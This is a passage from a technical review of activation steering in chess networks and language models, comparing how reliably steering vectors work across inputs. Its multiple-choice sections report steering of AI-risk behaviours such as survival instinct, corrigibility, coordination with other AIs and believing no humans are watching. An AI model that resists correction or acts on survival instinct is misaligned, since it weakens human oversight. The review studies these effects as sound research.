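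| Rating given to Maia-2 | No steering | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% |

The gain shrinks from 28 percentage points to about 1. In log odds, it shrinks by a factor of ten, from about 1.5 to 0.15. Part of the drop comes from the choice of positions, since Jiao and colleagues kept only those that Maia-2 gets right at high ratings. Poorly chosen steering strengths are a less likely cause, because the researchers tuned the strength separately for each concept and for nearly every rating.

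This intervention multiplies features by a factor between 2 and 20, so the change is larger in positions where the features are already active. That means it isn't quite a steering vector. Jiao and colleagues report how results vary between concepts, but not between positions. At ratings where Maia-2 originally went wrong, steering cut the share of moves that ignored the concept from 93.7% to 48.6% on average, with a large standard deviation of 23 points across 71 concepts.

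They also tested whether the network encodes less information about the board at low ratings. Linear probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. When they retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves, accuracy in the lowest band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the network still encodes the position at a low rating, and the rating mostly changes how much that information influences the move.

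### Making a chess engine less cautious

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network also plays well alone. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a version of the network with 15 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Earlier work had found signs of look-ahead in this version, meaning that it represents later moves of a winning line before it plays the first one.

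Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move, often a quiet, safe one. They call these forgotten puzzles. They suspected that the last layers shift the network's choice towards cautious moves, and tested this by steering against that shift.

An older version of Stockfish scores a position on separate concepts, such as king safety or the opponent's threats. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues used gradients to calculate which change to the activations would make the network favour moves that improve the score. They averaged these changes over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get one fixed vector to add at every square.

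Sandmann and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of a set of 10,000 puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this over 200 random splits. The best vector made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. Added at layer 13, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. A vector that promoted attacks on the opponent's king did nearly as well at layer 2, reaching 92.1% on the full set. By contrast, the board edits failed in the earliest layers of Karvonen's network. Sandmann and colleagues traced the puzzles recovered by steering at layer 2 and found that about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 seems to work by weakening a preference for safe moves in the late layers.

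At one fixed strength, the layer-13 vector gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. The benefit depended heavily on how close the network already was to the solution:

| Puzzles before steering | Result of steering |
|---|---|
| Solved at an intermediate layer, then forgotten | 62.4% recovered |
| Never solved at any layer | 34.4% solved |
| Solved in the final output | About 1.5% lost |

On a separate set of 8,595 forgotten puzzles, steering recovered 71.7%. Among the studies of strength or strategy, these counts come closest to reporting effects per position. One in five of the puzzles whose outcome changed did so for the worse, but these aren't necessarily anti-steerable inputs. The vector targets caution, and a less cautious network will fail some puzzles in which caution was right. Sandmann and colleagues don't report how much the vector shifted the network's caution, or the logit of the right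 move, in each puzzle.

### Directions for tactics

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, also built fixed vectors from gradients, one each for forks, pins and skewers (attacks along a line through one piece to another behind it). They used three early Maia models, convolutional networks trained on games by players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900. For each tactic, they took 40 puzzles and averaged the activation changes that would make the right move more likely.

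On new puzzles, the matching vector multiplied the probability of the right move by about 1.5 on average, with little difference between the three networks. This doesn't contradict the Maia-2 results, because the vectors were rescaled for each network to change its move probabilities by the same overall amount. Adding all three vectors to the 1500 network multiplied the probability of the right move by 2.2. Puzzles of each kind therefore benefited from the vectors for the other two, which suggests that the vectors partly share a general push towards tactical moves. The results are averages, and the error bars describe variation between repeated fits, so neither shows whether the right move became less likely on some puzzles.

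In the same study, Poupart and colleagues give a reason why subtracting average activations can fail to steer a tendency. They trained a small network to walk across a grid by either of two routes, with only its current location as input. Where the routes divide, the activations are identical whichever route the network then takes, so their difference is zero. Averages over the whole walk do differ, but the difference reflects where the network ended up, not the choice that led there. Contrastive activation addition left the probability of the desired route at 0.41, compared with 0.43 without steering, while the gradient method raised it to 0.82. Karvonen's networks don't have this problem because their input is the whole game, which by turn 25 contains plenty of evidence about the players.

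A vector can also have a large effect that has little to do with its label. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies how a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without search represents absolute pins, in which a piece can't legally move because it shields its king from attack. A linear probe could detect pins, and editing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of how good a position was.

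But a placebo direction nearly perpendicular to the pin direction had a larger effect at the same magnitude. It represented a broader property, whether a king lies in line with a piece that could attack along that line. The edits often changed the network's estimate of the position's value but rarely changed the move it recommended, which can happen if an edit raises or lowers the ratings of all the moves together. The paper's abstract gives no rates and no effects for individual positions.

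The placebo result matters for the other studies because a random vector is a weak control. Jiao and colleagues compared their concept features only with random ones. Sandmann and colleagues made a stronger comparison by steering with every concept in Stockfish's evaluation. A concept related to safety performed best in all 200 splits, though many of the other concepts also beat random vectors.

Directions for strategic concepts may also depend on familiar positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on the same 270-million-parameter network. They then tested the detectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Their best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They didn't steer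 the network, and 240 test positions is a small sample, but a steering vector built from one kind of game may well be less effective in another.

### Facts and tendencies in the same network

Karvonen's 50-million-parameter network allows the most direct comparison between the two kinds of target. Subtracting the vector for a piece produced moves that were legal on the edited board 92% of the time. Adding the skill vector raised the network's rating by 23 Elo points from one kind of starting position and 232 from another. Both experiments use the same network, training data and residual stream width, so a vector's effect can depend strongly on context even without a large model or natural language. In chess, the clearest cases involve a tendency, such as how well the model plays or how much a threat influences its move.

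The comparison is somewhat biased against the skill vector. As in Othello, the legality test doesn't show differences in the size of an edit's effect, while the win rate reflects small changes in move quality that add up over a game.

Some facts about the board are also hard to edit. Whether a piece is pinned is as definite as which square it stands on, but the pin edits rarely changed the recommended move. A pin follows from where the pieces are, and editing the direction that represents pins may not change how the network represents the pieces. Later layers may then work out again whether the piece is pinned.

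## Multiple-choice tests of steering in language models

Most evidence on how the effect of steering varies between inputs in language models comes from questions with two possible answers, which give a separate score for each input. The best-known early study of this kind reported only averages.

### Average effects on seven behaviours

Panickssery and colleagues built a CAA vector for each of seven behaviours, using between 290 and 1,000 question pairs, and tested each vector on 50 held-out questions. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour when the vector is subtracted or added at strength 1 in layer 13. Corrigibility here means willingness to let people change the model's goals, and myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

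| Behaviour | 7B, subtracted | 7B, no vector | 7B, added | 13B, subtracted | 13B, no vector | 13B, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
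| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

In both models, every behaviour scored higher with the vector added than with it subtracted, and Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA steers all seven consistently. Subtracting the vector always lowered the score relative to the unsteered model, but adding it also lowered the score for sycophancy in both models and for myopic reward in the smaller one.

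In the smaller model, average sycophancy fell from 0.69 to 0.62, a total drop of about 3.5 across 50 questions. No question can drop by more than 1, so the vector must have moved at least four questions the wrong way, and it probably moved many more by smaller amounts. Some questions may also have moved the wrong way for the behaviours whose averages rose, but averages can't show how many.

### A slope for every question

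Tan and colleagues looked at the individual questions. They used 40 datasets and tested Qwen 1.5 14B Chat as well as Llama 2 7B Chat. Most datasets come from a public collection with 1,000 questions per behaviour. These cover personality traits, political and religious views, and attitudes that matter for AI risk, such as an interest in gaining power.

Tan and colleagues built each vector from 40% of a dataset, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. The best layer was nearly always 13 in Llama and 21 in Qwen, even for the datasets where steering worked worst, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

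They added the vector at the last token of the prompt. Because their seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, are symmetric around zero, the slope that measures a question's steerability simplifies to

$$s = \frac{1}{7}\Big[\,0.5\,(m_{0.5} - m_{-0.5}) + (m_{1} - m_{-1}) + 1.5\,(m_{1.5} - m_{-1.5})\Big]$$

where $m_\alpha$ is the logit difference between the two answers at strength $\alpha$. The unsteered score, $m_0$, has dropped out. The slope therefore compares adding the vector with subtracting it, and doesn't compare steering with leaving the model alone. Suppose a question behaved like the sycophancy averages above, with a lower score whichever way the vector pointed. Its slope would be positive as long as subtracting did more harm than adding. Braun's definition, which compares strength 1 with no steering, would count the same question as anti-steerable.

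For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. When the median slope was high, as it was for willingness to accept a new goal neither better nor worse than the old one, the slopes formed a single broad hump. When the median was low, they more often formed two humps, one on each side of the median, as they did for myopic reward. In some datasets one hump lay below zero, and in several, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

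A share near half is about the worst possible result. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would help and hurt about equally often, and a researcher could reverse the sign of a vector that hurt much more often than it helped. In a dataset with two humps, the vector may have large effects on most questions even when the median is near zero, because those effects go in opposite directions.

### Steerability bias

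The answer format explains some of this variation. Tan and colleagues made "A" the matching answer in half the questions and "B" in the other half. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, they also balanced "Yes" and "No", which gave four equal groups. The average slopes differed greatly between groups, whereas the vector would work equally well in all of them if only the behaviour mattered. They call this difference steerability bias.

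The favoured letter depended on the dataset. The vector for accepting a neutral new goal worked better when the matching answer was "B", while a vector for self-awareness as a language model worked better when it was "A". Neither letter was favoured overall, but vectors tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes", with many exceptions.

A simple model shows how this produces reversals. Suppose that each unit of steering strength raises the matching answer by $b$ logits relative to the other answer, and also raises "A" by $u$ logits relative to "B", whatever the question. Then

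$$s = \begin{cases} b + u & \text{if the matching answer is A} \\ b - u & \text{if the matching answer is B} \end{cases}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, half the questions have a slope of 1.5 and the other half have a slope of −0.5. The second half are anti-steerable, even though the vector promotes the behaviour. The average slope is $b$, because $u$ cancels out over a balanced test set, so a study that reported only averages would miss the bias.

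The bias survives balanced training data, even though the difference between the letters cancels out of the vector. Adding the vector can still affect the letters, because almost any change in the middle of a network will probably shift the logits of "A" and "B" by slightly different amounts. To steer correctly, the later layers also have to match the desired behaviour to the right letter on each question, and they may do this better for some arrangements of the answers than for others.

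Calibration doesn't help either. If a model generally prefers "A", researchers can subtract a fixed amount from the logit for "A", but this moves the whole line for a question up or down without changing its slope.

In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variance in slopes. In others, most of the variance remained unexplained, and Tan and colleagues suspect further biases of the same kind. One way to look for them, used in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), is to fix the vector, layer and strength before changing how the answers are labelled.

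### Changing the prompt

In practice, people will use a steering vector with prompts that differ from the ones it came from. To test how well vectors work under different prompts, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either at the start of the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation. For the belief that no humans are watching, the sentence told the model that it believed it was, or wasn't, being watched. They built vectors under one prompt, rescaled them to the same length, and tested them under another prompt.

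Datasets that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But slopes were lower on average under the new prompt, especially for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This correlation was weak (0.26 in Llama and 0.46 in Qwen, ignoring the sign). Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

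In earlier results by Panickssery and colleagues, adding the corrigibility vector to the 13-billion-parameter model raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83 when there was no system prompt, but only from 0.53 to 0.59 when the system prompt told the model never to let users change it. The starting scores are close, so measuring in probabilities doesn't explain the difference. By contrast, the survival-instinct vector added 0.28 both without a system prompt and with one that pushed the model in the opposite direction.

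These results are all averages over a dataset. Tan and colleagues also found that datasets with a wide spread of slopes under one prompt tended to have a wide spread under another. This does not show whether steering reverses on the same questions under both prompts.

### Building the vector from different prompts

The usual way of building a CAA vector may be too crude, since appending a single letter to a question may do little to bring out a trait such as sycophancy. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 of the same datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat.

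They varied three parts of the prompt: the appended answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples that show or avoid it. Using these alone and in every combination gives seven prompt types. When a prompt had no appended letter, they recorded the activations at its end, just before the model would answer. They built each vector from 250 samples and tested it on 500 others at strength 1. The test questions always had the same format.

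All seven prompt types raised the average score, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the prompt type, the score moved the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%.

Braun's thesis breaks these results down further. On the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, depending on the prompt type, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and some prompt types lowered the average score.

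Results in the thesis also make it less likely that the vectors suffered from too little data, one of the reasons Tan and colleagues suggested for behaviours that wouldn't steer. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, which slightly inflates the similarity, but adding more pairs of the same kind would evidently change the vector very little.

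Vectors built from instructions converged even faster. With as few as ten pairs, their similarity to the final vector was typically above 0.9. Yet they steered the model the wrong way on about as many questions as the other vectors did. Even a very precisely estimated vector can therefore steer the model the wrong way on a third of the questions.

The seven prompt types performed about equally well but produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The datasets that were easy to steer were mostly the same for each prompt type, and for many pairs of prompt types the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much lower, and some were negative, particularly for vectors built from the five examples alone.

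Whether a question is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the question, so the reversals can't be explained simply by a fixed set of questions in the dataset that resist steering. However, Braun acknowledges that the test format matched the standard way of building vectors, which may have put some of the other prompt types at a disadvantage.

Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts won't fix it. The experiment supports the claim about prompts fairly well, at least for the seven prompt types tested. The claim about representation rests mostly on geometric measurements, such as how closely the differences within training pairs agree in direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* looks for similar predictors of the average slope.

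When the differences within pairs point in various directions, they partly cancel, so their average is a shorter vector. Relative to a typical difference within a pair, Braun's vectors for the least steerable datasets were at most about half as long as those for the most steerable. Some slopes may therefore be low because the same nominal strength gave a weaker push. But a shorter vector wouldn't by itself reverse the effect of steering on a question.

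### What a two-answer score can miss

The multiple-choice design is sensitive to reversals and needs little compute. Testing 500 questions at seven steering strengths takes only 3,500 short runs of the model, with no judge and no random sampling of text.

But the score depends on a single answer token. Tan and colleagues defend this on the grounds that "A" and "B" consistently had the two highest logits, and that earlier work had found that the text after the letter usually agrees with it. The letter can still be misleading. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score (see the table above). In free text, the same vector at the same strength raised GPT-4's average rating of sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10, although both ratings are low.

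The share of anti-steerable questions also doesn't reflect the size of the shift. If steering lowers the score on a question from 4 logits to 3, the probability of the matching answer falls from 98% to 95%. The model still gives the matching answer, but the question counts as anti-steerable, just like one where the answer changes.

How much this matters depends on how large the wrong-way shifts are. In the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was 2 to 3 logits, and 10% to 23% of questions shifted the wrong way. If the effects follow a bell curve, those questions lost roughly 1 to 2 logits each. The true distributions may well have another shape, but the estimate suggests that many reversals are not tiny. A loss of 1 logit would lower the chance of the matching answer from 50% to 27%, though it would often leave the answer unchanged if the model started with a strong preference.

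A standard deviation or a histogram would separate small reversals from large ones. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of multiple-choice tests for steering methods, includes the variance of the effect across inputs among its measures. Studies also use terms differently. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses "anti-steerable" for the roughly one quarter of prompts that barely respond at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off-topic. That quarter isn't comparable with the 29% to 43% that moved the wrong way in the experiment by Braun and colleagues.

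### Scoring a chess model in the same way

A similar test is possible in chess. When steering deletes a piece, the score could compare the model's preference for moving that piece with its preference for the strongest alternative. A researcher could then vary the steering strength and fit a slope for each position. None of the board-editing studies described earlier reports such slopes, but one nearly shows what their signs would be.

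Before the edit, the piece that Davis and colleagues deleted was always their network's first choice. It remained so in only 0.05% of cases, so its lead over the strongest alternative must have shrunk in at least 99.95% of them. Even in the best language dataset, 3% of questions moved the wrong way, so chess would look far more uniform by this measure.

The comparison between chess and language isn't quite fair, because the network favoured the piece in all of these positions before the edit. An equivalent language test would use only questions where the model initially prefers the non-matching answer. Davis and colleagues also used an edit strong enough to change the network's first choice almost every time, while a language vector at strength 1 often isn't strong enough to do that. The spread in their results suggests that the size of the effect could still vary a lot in chess.

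The chess test is also less demanding, because deleting a pawn from c2 should always make the same few moves less likely. A language model's steering vector, when tested on shuffled answers, has to favour "A" on half the questions and "B" on the other half. The pawn deletion is more like a multiple-choice test in which the matching answer is always "A", so a vector that only promoted "A" would succeed on every question.

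This probably doesn't explain most of the contrast, because Othello edits have no such advantage. The moves that become legal when a disc changes colour depend on the rest of the board, but at least 95% of the vector flips by Nanda and colleagues produced no errors. A researcher could apply Karvonen's skill vector to individual chess positions and compare the logits of the best move and a common mistake. This would be closer to the language tests, because the best move changes from position to position, as the right letter does in a shuffled test.

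## Free-text tests of steering in language models

A multiple-choice test ends after one token, but people mostly use language models to write whole answers. Steering a whole answer has to produce the target behavior while leaving a reply that makes sense and addresses the prompt. The vector is also usually applied many times in one answer.

### Steering at every token

A language model writes one token at a time, so a researcher who adds a vector at every step adds it 200 times in a 200-token answer. The effects can build up because the model chooses each new token based on the steered text so far. The steered activations also affect later tokens directly, through the attention cache, where the model keeps information about earlier tokens. *VERS* (2026), which steers models that reason at length before answering, cites evidence that editing every token makes the output incoherent after a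 few turns of conversation. Braun describes a similar result, in which vectors built from worked examples made text less fluent when they acted over many steps.

Less frequent edits seem to avoid this. *VERS* adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, to stop a model from expressing doubt. It removed at least 99% of the detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph. In a separate check, 789 finished answers were run through the model with and without the vector, and the edited activations in the cache barely changed the probabilities of later tokens.

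The choice of tokens also affects how strong the vector can be. For a Gemma and a Llama model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set the maximum strength at 3 when steering all tokens, 5 when steering the whole prompt, and 50 (Gemma) or 80 (Llama) when steering only the output. These limits were chosen, not measured as the points where the text breaks down, but they suggest that steering the prompt can do more harm than steering throughout the answer.

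*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations on the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A fixed vector, by contrast, changes the activations by the same amount at every token it is added to, including those where the instruction had little effect.

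### From answer letters to whole answers

Vectors that work on multiple-choice questions don't always work on free text. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each layer and strength using multiple-choice questions, then kept them fixed. On new questions of the same kind, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the original questions.

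Raj then used the same settings on 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted. Hallucination increased in both cases, possibly because steering with either sign slightly damages the model's answers and a judge counts the resulting errors as hallucinations. If so, it is hard to tell from a hallucination test whether a vector worked or only damaged the answers.

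The averages also leave out some of the worst answers, because Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of answers before the judging. Each set contained three answers from one model to one prompt, and in the excluded sets at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, when Raj steered it away from refusal or towards hallucination. Raj didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones.

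### The outcomes of 1.4 million steered answers

The largest free-text test covers smaller models. Fan and colleagues built a dataset called ASTEER to study when steering succeeds and whether the first few tokens can predict it. They chose 150 concepts, ranging from the use of emojis to the persona of a sceptical reviewer, and 50 prompts from a public set of instructions. For each concept and model they made a mean-difference vector and a probe vector from 50 examples that showed the concept and 50 that didn't. They tested the first at 45 strengths and the second at 18, adding the vector at every generation step. With three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, this gives

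$$150 \times 50 \times (45 + 18) \times 3 = 1{,}417{,}500$$

answers. GPT-5-nano labelled each one as under-steered, successful or over-steered.

All the models and both kinds of vector showed the same pattern. As the strength increased, the share of under-steered answers fell steadily and the share of over-steered answers rose steadily. The success rate rose and then fell. These are the overall success rates:

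| Model | Mean-difference vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

These rates average over all the strengths tested, including many that were far too weak or far too strong, so they understate how well steering works at a well-chosen strength. If a mean-difference vector worked at 8 of the 45 strengths for every prompt and concept, its overall rate would be 18%, even though a researcher who picked the right strength each time would always succeed. Testing more extreme strengths would lower the rate further without changing the vector. For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to which model or method is best.

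Choosing a better steering strength helps only if that strength works in many cases. When Fan and colleagues pooled all concepts and prompts, the success rate stayed low at every strength. So no single strength worked for most combinations of concept and prompt, either because different combinations needed different strengths or because no strength worked for some of them.

Prompts accounted for some of this variation, but concepts accounted for more. Some concepts had a wide range of workable strengths, while for others a small increase in strength took the answers from under-steered to over-steered. The smaller effect of prompts is encouraging for anyone who wants to tune one strength per concept and use it on every prompt.

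The comparison pools 150 concepts for each prompt, so it shows how easy the prompt is to steer in general, but not whether it is unusually resistant to a particular concept. For example, an enthusiastic tone might need little steering strength on a travel question and a lot on a tax question, while a cautious tone might need the reverse. Averaging over concepts would hide both differences.

The curves for single concepts show more about how evenly a vector works across inputs. If nearly all the prompts for a concept switch from under-steered to successful at about the same strength, the vector must act on them fairly evenly. A gradual change is harder to interpret because prompts switch at different strengths, even if each has a wide workable range.

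### How reliable the labels are

Fan and colleagues checked the labels on 600 answers, 100 for each combination of model and vector type. Besides its kappa of 0.83 with human annotators, GPT-5-nano had a kappa of 0.74 with the larger model GPT-5.5. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the three labels were equally common, the two sides would agree on one third of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.83 would then mean that they agreed on 89% of answers, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean 83%. This is high enough to trust the shape of the curves, each of which is based on many thousands of answers. The label on a single answer is less reliable, especially because "successful" lies between the two kinds of failure.

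The labels also lie on one scale, from 0 for under-steered to 2 for over-steered. The judge must label gibberish as over-steered even if the concept never appeared. Answers can therefore go from missing the concept to being incoherent without ever succeeding, and the over-steered label won't show that an incoherent answer also lacked the concept. Rating the concept and fluency separately keeps this information.

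### Strength and fluency

One way to measure damage without a judge is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts existing text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity goes up if steering damages the model's general language ability.

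Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, measured how perplexity changed with steering strength on Gemma 2 2B. They compared four ways of making a steering vector, including CAA and their own method, which selects features from a sparse autoencoder. They scaled all vectors to length 1, so the strength was the length of the vector added to the residual stream. Averaged over nine targets, perplexity began to rise sharply near a strength of 40 for all four methods. Below that strength, a vector taken directly from one autoencoder feature raised perplexity more than the others did.

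Accuracy on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, stayed close to normal up to a steering strength of about 50, dropped steeply between 50 and 150, and approached zero above 150. Guessing would get about a quarter of the four-option MMLU questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Soo and colleagues suggest that the turning point is universal, but their evidence for it comes from one layer of one model.

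The strength that best expresses the target can be higher than the strength at which perplexity starts to rise. For the target "love", Soo and colleagues report a best strength of 80 on the same model, which is twice as high. Their sample answers at that strength are readable, but at only 33 tokens long they leave little room for damage to accumulate.

Steering can also damage text before it stops being fluent. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered models as they summarised documents and found that at high strengths they invented facts that fitted the target, particularly when the target was a sentiment. At still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. A judge who checked only for the target and for fluent sentences might pass a summary with invented facts.

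A stricter quality requirement reduces the number of usable settings. For each combination of model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three benchmarks, including MMLU, within a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no such setting, and 9 of the other 24 kept both their effect and their benchmark scores on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 kept both. Some failures at the tighter limit may come from statistical uncertainty, since Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit.

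Even the settings chosen at 3 points worsened results on other measures. Perplexity rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by about 10 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) set a minimum for the judge's ratings of fluency and relevance, each out of 2. As the minimum rose, the number of concepts on which every method and model passed fell from 50 to 11, and above 1.7 none were left. A quality filter like this can make steering look better, since one method's average improvement rose from 96% to 119% as the filter removed concepts that the method handled badly.

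### Behaviours that resist steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using mean-difference vectors at one layer and 1,000 test prompts per behaviour. GPT-4.1 rated how well each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table compares steering with simply telling the same model how to behave:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
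|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. That would explain the result for public figures, which also did worst in a second experiment that varied the steering strength. The rest of the ranking is less certain, because in the second experiment stock characters reached some of the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner.

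The behaviour ratings also don't measure whether an answer is coherent or relevant. Steering lowered average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to 44.0, compared with about 80. Some of the high scores may therefore come from answers that showed the trait but ignored the question. Hallucination was among the behaviours where steering beat prompting by the most, with a gain of over 60 points. As in Raj's experiment, part of that gain could come from the judge counting damaged output as success.

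Steering toward a concept may also fail because of the vector rather than the concept. On Gemma 2 2B, Soo and colleagues multiplied a score for the target by a score for coherence, both between 0 and 1. For the target "London", CAA scored 0.03 and their own method scored 0.52 at the same layer, so a study using only CAA would have counted London among the concepts that can't be steered.

### AxBench and later results

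In early 2025, steering vectors scored far below prompting on a large benchmark of this kind, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on 500 concepts at each of four layers. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 2, using the same harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency as Yang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of its prompts and tested it on the rest. Mean-difference vectors averaged 0.239, sparse autoencoder features 0.165, probe vectors 0.098 and prompting 0.894.

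Under this rule, every answer scores either zero or at least 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of the answers scored above zero, even with the steering strength tuned to each concept. Some of those answers may have scored above zero without steering, since *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found that unsteered models averaged about 0.16 on 50 AxBench concepts.

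Part of the difficulty came from the concepts. Wu and colleagues took them from automatically generated descriptions of autoencoder features, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", which are hard to work into an ordinary reply, so Fan and colleagues wrote their own list.

Later work improved on most of these results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected autoencoder features by their effect on the model's output, and this made them competitive with the best steering methods in the original study. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled the features using tagged forum posts and came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, but not to that of prompting.

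Heyman and Vandeputte changed how the vectors were made. They trained one fixed vector per layer to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt produces, and added all of them at once. In another version, the strength also varied from token to token. These are the scores on the two AxBench tests that use concepts from layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
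| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The fixed vectors beat prompting on the smaller model and nearly matched it on the larger one. The early AxBench scores therefore reflect particular vectors being weak at a single layer more than a general limit on adding fixed directions. The result also supports the idea that the contrast with games comes partly from editing one layer instead of several.

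In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed vector with a small network that computes a different change for each token. The network beat prompting on concepts it hadn't seen in training, scoring 1.015 against 0.762 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.113 against 1.091 on the larger one. The fixed mean-difference vectors used for comparison still collapsed at high strengths.

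### Over-steering and under-steering as one problem

Under-steering and over-steering can both come from using one strength for inputs that need different ones. Suppose the concept appears in the answer to prompt $i$ at strength $a_i$, and the answer falls apart at strength $b_i$. Steering succeeds on that prompt if $a_i \leq \alpha < b_i$, and a single strength works on every prompt only if

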